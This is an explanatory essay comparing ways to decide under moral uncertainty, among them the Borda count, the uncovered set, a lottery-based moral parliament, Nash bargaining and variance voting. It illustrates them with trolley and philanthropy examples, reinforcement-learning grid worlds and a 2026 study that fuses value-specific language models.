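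One objection to the Borda count concerns how the agent divides up its options. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie diverts it with a switch, killing one person, or pushes a large man in front of it. She has 40% confidence in utilitarianism, which in this example ranks the switch first, then pushing, then doing nothing. She has 30% confidence in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. Under one of them, switching and pushing are equally bad, and under the second, pushing is worse.

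If an option gets one point for each option below it and loses one for each option above it, flipping the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. Now suppose the switch can move left or right, with the same effect. Moving it either way still scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 because the Kantian theories rank it above one more option. Under this scoring rule, adding the second direction means that Sophie should do nothing and let five people die.

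MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving every option a size. If using the switch has size 1/3, moving it left and moving it right each have size 1/6. Under each theory, an option earns points based on the total size of the options ranked below it, so dividing an option doesn't change the result. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that these sizes can be assigned in a natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Tarsney also objects that the Borda count treats theories that only rank options as if they measured how far apart the options are.

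As an alternative, Tarsney suggests the uncovered set, which excludes an option if another beats it by a majority and does at least as well against every other option. In Sophie's case, only doing nothing remains, however many ways the switch can move, because the Kantian theories have a 60% majority. But when majority preferences form a cycle among three options, all three remain.

Tarsney says that this method mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to majority methods. It does well in the commander's case, where more confidence in theory 5 changes the uncovered options from A, B and D to A, C and D, so that theory's favourite, C, replaces B. But the commander still has to choose among three options, whereas the Borda count picks one.

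### A parliament that votes by lottery

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Suppose a philanthropist has 60% confidence in a theory on which only humans matter, and 40% in one on which all sentient animals matter. The scores below come from an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), with grants added as the options. Each theory's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0.

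| Grant | Humans-only theory | All-species theory |
|---|---|---|
| A: cash for poor families | 1 | 0 |
| B: eradicating a disease that harms people and animals | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C: a campaign for vegan diets | 0 | 1 |

If every delegate votes for their favourite, the lottery has a 60% chance of picking A and a 40% chance of picking C. That is worth 0.6 by the humans-only theory and 0.4 by the all-species theory, so both groups do better if they agree to vote for B, which is worth 0.7 to each. Under ordinary majority voting, the humans-only delegates could impose A, so they would have no reason to negotiate. With a lottery, even a small minority's votes change the odds, so the majority has something to gain by winning them over.

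Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the lottery because the lottery doesn't rank the options. It gives each of the three jobs in the majority cycle a one-third chance. If delegates vote for their favourites, nobody votes for a job that is worse than another on every theory, and no theory always decides the outcome unless the agent is certain of that theory. The drawback is that the agent sometimes acts on a theory it considers very unlikely.

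To avoid this drawback, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but that the option with the most votes win. A real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the agent can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. However, the method then no longer escapes Arrow's theorem. If three equally likely theories rank three options in the same pattern as in the example of the three jobs, and the agent considers only two options at a time, the delegates have no compromise to negotiate, so the majority wins each vote and the results again form a cycle.

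Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect, but doubt that an agent can avoid it without taking on another serious problem. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is reckless in the way fanaticism is, too timid about accepting small risks for enormous gains, or intransitive.

Threats are a problem even if the agent actually holds the lottery. Suppose the philanthropist could also make grant D, which scores 0.9 by the all-species theory but −5 by the humans-only theory. The all-species delegates can threaten to vote for D unless everyone votes for C. If the others refuse and vote for A, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4 by the humans-only theory. Giving in is worth 0, so they should give in if they believe the threat. A minority can therefore get everything it wants by threatening to vote for something the majority considers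 terrible.

Without negotiation, delegates have no reason to do this, because a ballot matters only if the lottery selects it, so each delegate should name their favourite. But then nobody votes for B either. The agent could allow deals and forbid threats, though it would need to distinguish a threat from a sincere statement of what a delegate will do if talks fail. That is hard in the example, because D really is the all-species theory's second choice.

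### Bargaining over gains

A bargaining rule replaces the negotiations with a formula. John Nash proposed the standard one in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version that weights theories by the agent's confidence in them. The agent picks the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the option's value by theory *i* and *d*ᵢ is the value of failing to agree. As when the scientist multiplied scores, changing a theory's unit doesn't affect the choice, so the theories don't need a common scale. Dividing a theory into several identical versions doesn't matter either, because their exponents add up to the original one.

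In the philanthropist's case, suppose failing to agree is worth 0 to both theories. A and C then score 0, because each gives one theory no gain. B scores 0.7^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that B also beats every lottery over the three grants if the agent's confidence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. The table compares the rules and shows what happens if a change of units multiplies the all-species theory's scores by ten.

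| Method | Original scores | All-species scores times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | A | A |
| Expected moral value | B | C |
| Nash bargaining | B | B |
| Random ballot without negotiation | A 60%, C 40% | A 60%, C 40% |
| Random ballot with a deal | B | B |

With the original scores, A, B and C have expected values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. After the change, the values are 0.6, 3.22 and 4. As with the rescaled wolf module, switching from B to C is a mistake if only the unit has changed. But if animals do have ten times as much at stake, expected value is the only method here that takes this into account.

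Nash bargaining instead depends on a disagreement point, and imaginary negotiations between theories have no obvious one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, the result of a random ballot, or that of doing nothing. With only two options, the worst-score version selects the same lottery that a random ballot would produce.

Some disagreement points bring back fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and each theory assigns a value of 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's. If failing to agree is worth −100 by the likelier theory and 0 by the other, Nash bargaining picks the unlikely theory's favourite. Disagreement is so bad by the likelier theory that this theory has almost no bargaining power. The threat to vote for grant D worked the same way.

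The formula can also look more cautious than it is. Suppose the philanthropist is dividing a fixed sum between two charities, each valued by only one theory, and every dollar does the same amount of good. With the worst scores as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining recommends a 60–40 split. Many people like to divide their donations this way. But, as with the product of averages in the cake example, the rule ranks this split equal to a lottery that gives one charity a 60% chance of receiving all the money and the other a 40% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would accept the lottery instead.

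### Deciding one thing at a time

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main example of what can go wrong, Jenny faces two separate choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, but gives far more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless, but gives far more weight to not killing.

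| Combined choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 under both theories. If she applies it to the two choices together, with the worst available scores as the disagreement point, she chooses the second row, which is worth 9 under both theories. Maximizing expected moral value leads her to that row whether she considers the choices separately or together, provided the theories' scores are comparable.

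Jenny could treat all the decisions she will ever make as a single choice, but nobody can do that calculation. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same difficulty. When it decides each matter separately, delegates can't trade a vote they care little about for one they care about more.

Other methods that avoid comparing theories can also fail over a series of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson found that the rule he had defended with Torpman sometimes recommends choices that together are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent considers possible. The same is true of the Borda count and of choosing the option most likely to be right.

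These results strongly support expected moral value when the theories have a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer some version of it to Nash bargaining overall, and regard fanaticism as the best remaining reason to disagree.

### Trolley problems for learning agents

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried to implement these ideas in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Their agents learn to act in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Another version lets the agent push a large man onto the track, and another adds a "doomsday" option.

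In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learning agent that spends a limited budget on votes for or against each action. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, not to Nash's bargaining formula. A theory can save its votes for decisions that matter more to it, but when there is only one decision, it spends them all. The theory with more weight then wins, whether five lives are at stake or five hundred, and the overall agent doesn't choose a compromise.

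The other method, variance voting, is what MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no unit. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, then averages them, with the aim of giving equally likely theories equal influence. Here is an example with made-up scores.

| Action | Deaths | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
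|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Divert the trolley | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Push the man | 1 | −1 | −4 |

The two sets of scores already have the same variance, so the agent can average them directly. It chooses the compromise, diverting the trolley, whenever its confidence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

A doomsday action that kills 300 people would score −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the duty-based theory. It would never be the best action under either theory, but adding it makes the utilitarian scores vary far more. After rescaling, the differences between the original actions shrink by a factor of about 76 for utilitarianism but only about 2 for the duty-based theory. An agent with equal confidence in both theories now does nothing, so five people die instead of two. Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday environment demonstrates this weakness. To fix it, Greaves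 and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only among options that aren't worse than some other option under every theory.

### Combining moral perspectives in a language model

Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, compared scores with ranks in a system that answers moral questions. They trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model, each to emphasise one value: authority, care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. Combining the models' verdicts poses the same problem as combining the verdicts of moral theories, although the weights in this system don't represent confidence in those theories.

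The system works as follows.

1. Each of the five models answers the question.
2. Another language model breaks the answers into short statements that each make a single moral claim.
3. A classifier scores every statement on each of the five values.
4. The system combines the scores, or the ranks derived from them, for each of the 26 possible groups of two or more values.
5. It keeps one of the resulting statements and rewrites it as an answer.

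Averaging the ranks is equivalent to a Borda count. The researchers also tried giving more weight to values whose pattern of scores differed more from the others'. To measure how closely each final answer resembled one revised by a person, they used ROUGE-L, which is based on shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. A higher score on either means a closer match.

| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
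|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.138 | 0.866 |
| Best earlier method of combining values | 0.145 | 0.875 |
| Average score | 0.159 | 0.883 |
| Average rank | 0.169 | 0.885 |
| Weighted rank | 0.169 | 0.885 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that combining several moral perspectives improves alignment with human values. However, their system makes its final choice among the 26 candidates by comparing them with the human answer, which is also the answer it is tested against. It therefore gets up to 26 attempts at each question and submits the closest, while a single model gets one. Some of its advantage probably comes from this selection, which couldn't work the same way on a new question with no human answer.

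The comparison between ranks and scores is fairer, because both methods get the same number of attempts. Ranks did slightly better, and the researchers attribute this to the differences between the five sets of scores. Resemblance to a human answer can't show whether either method gave the five values equal influence.
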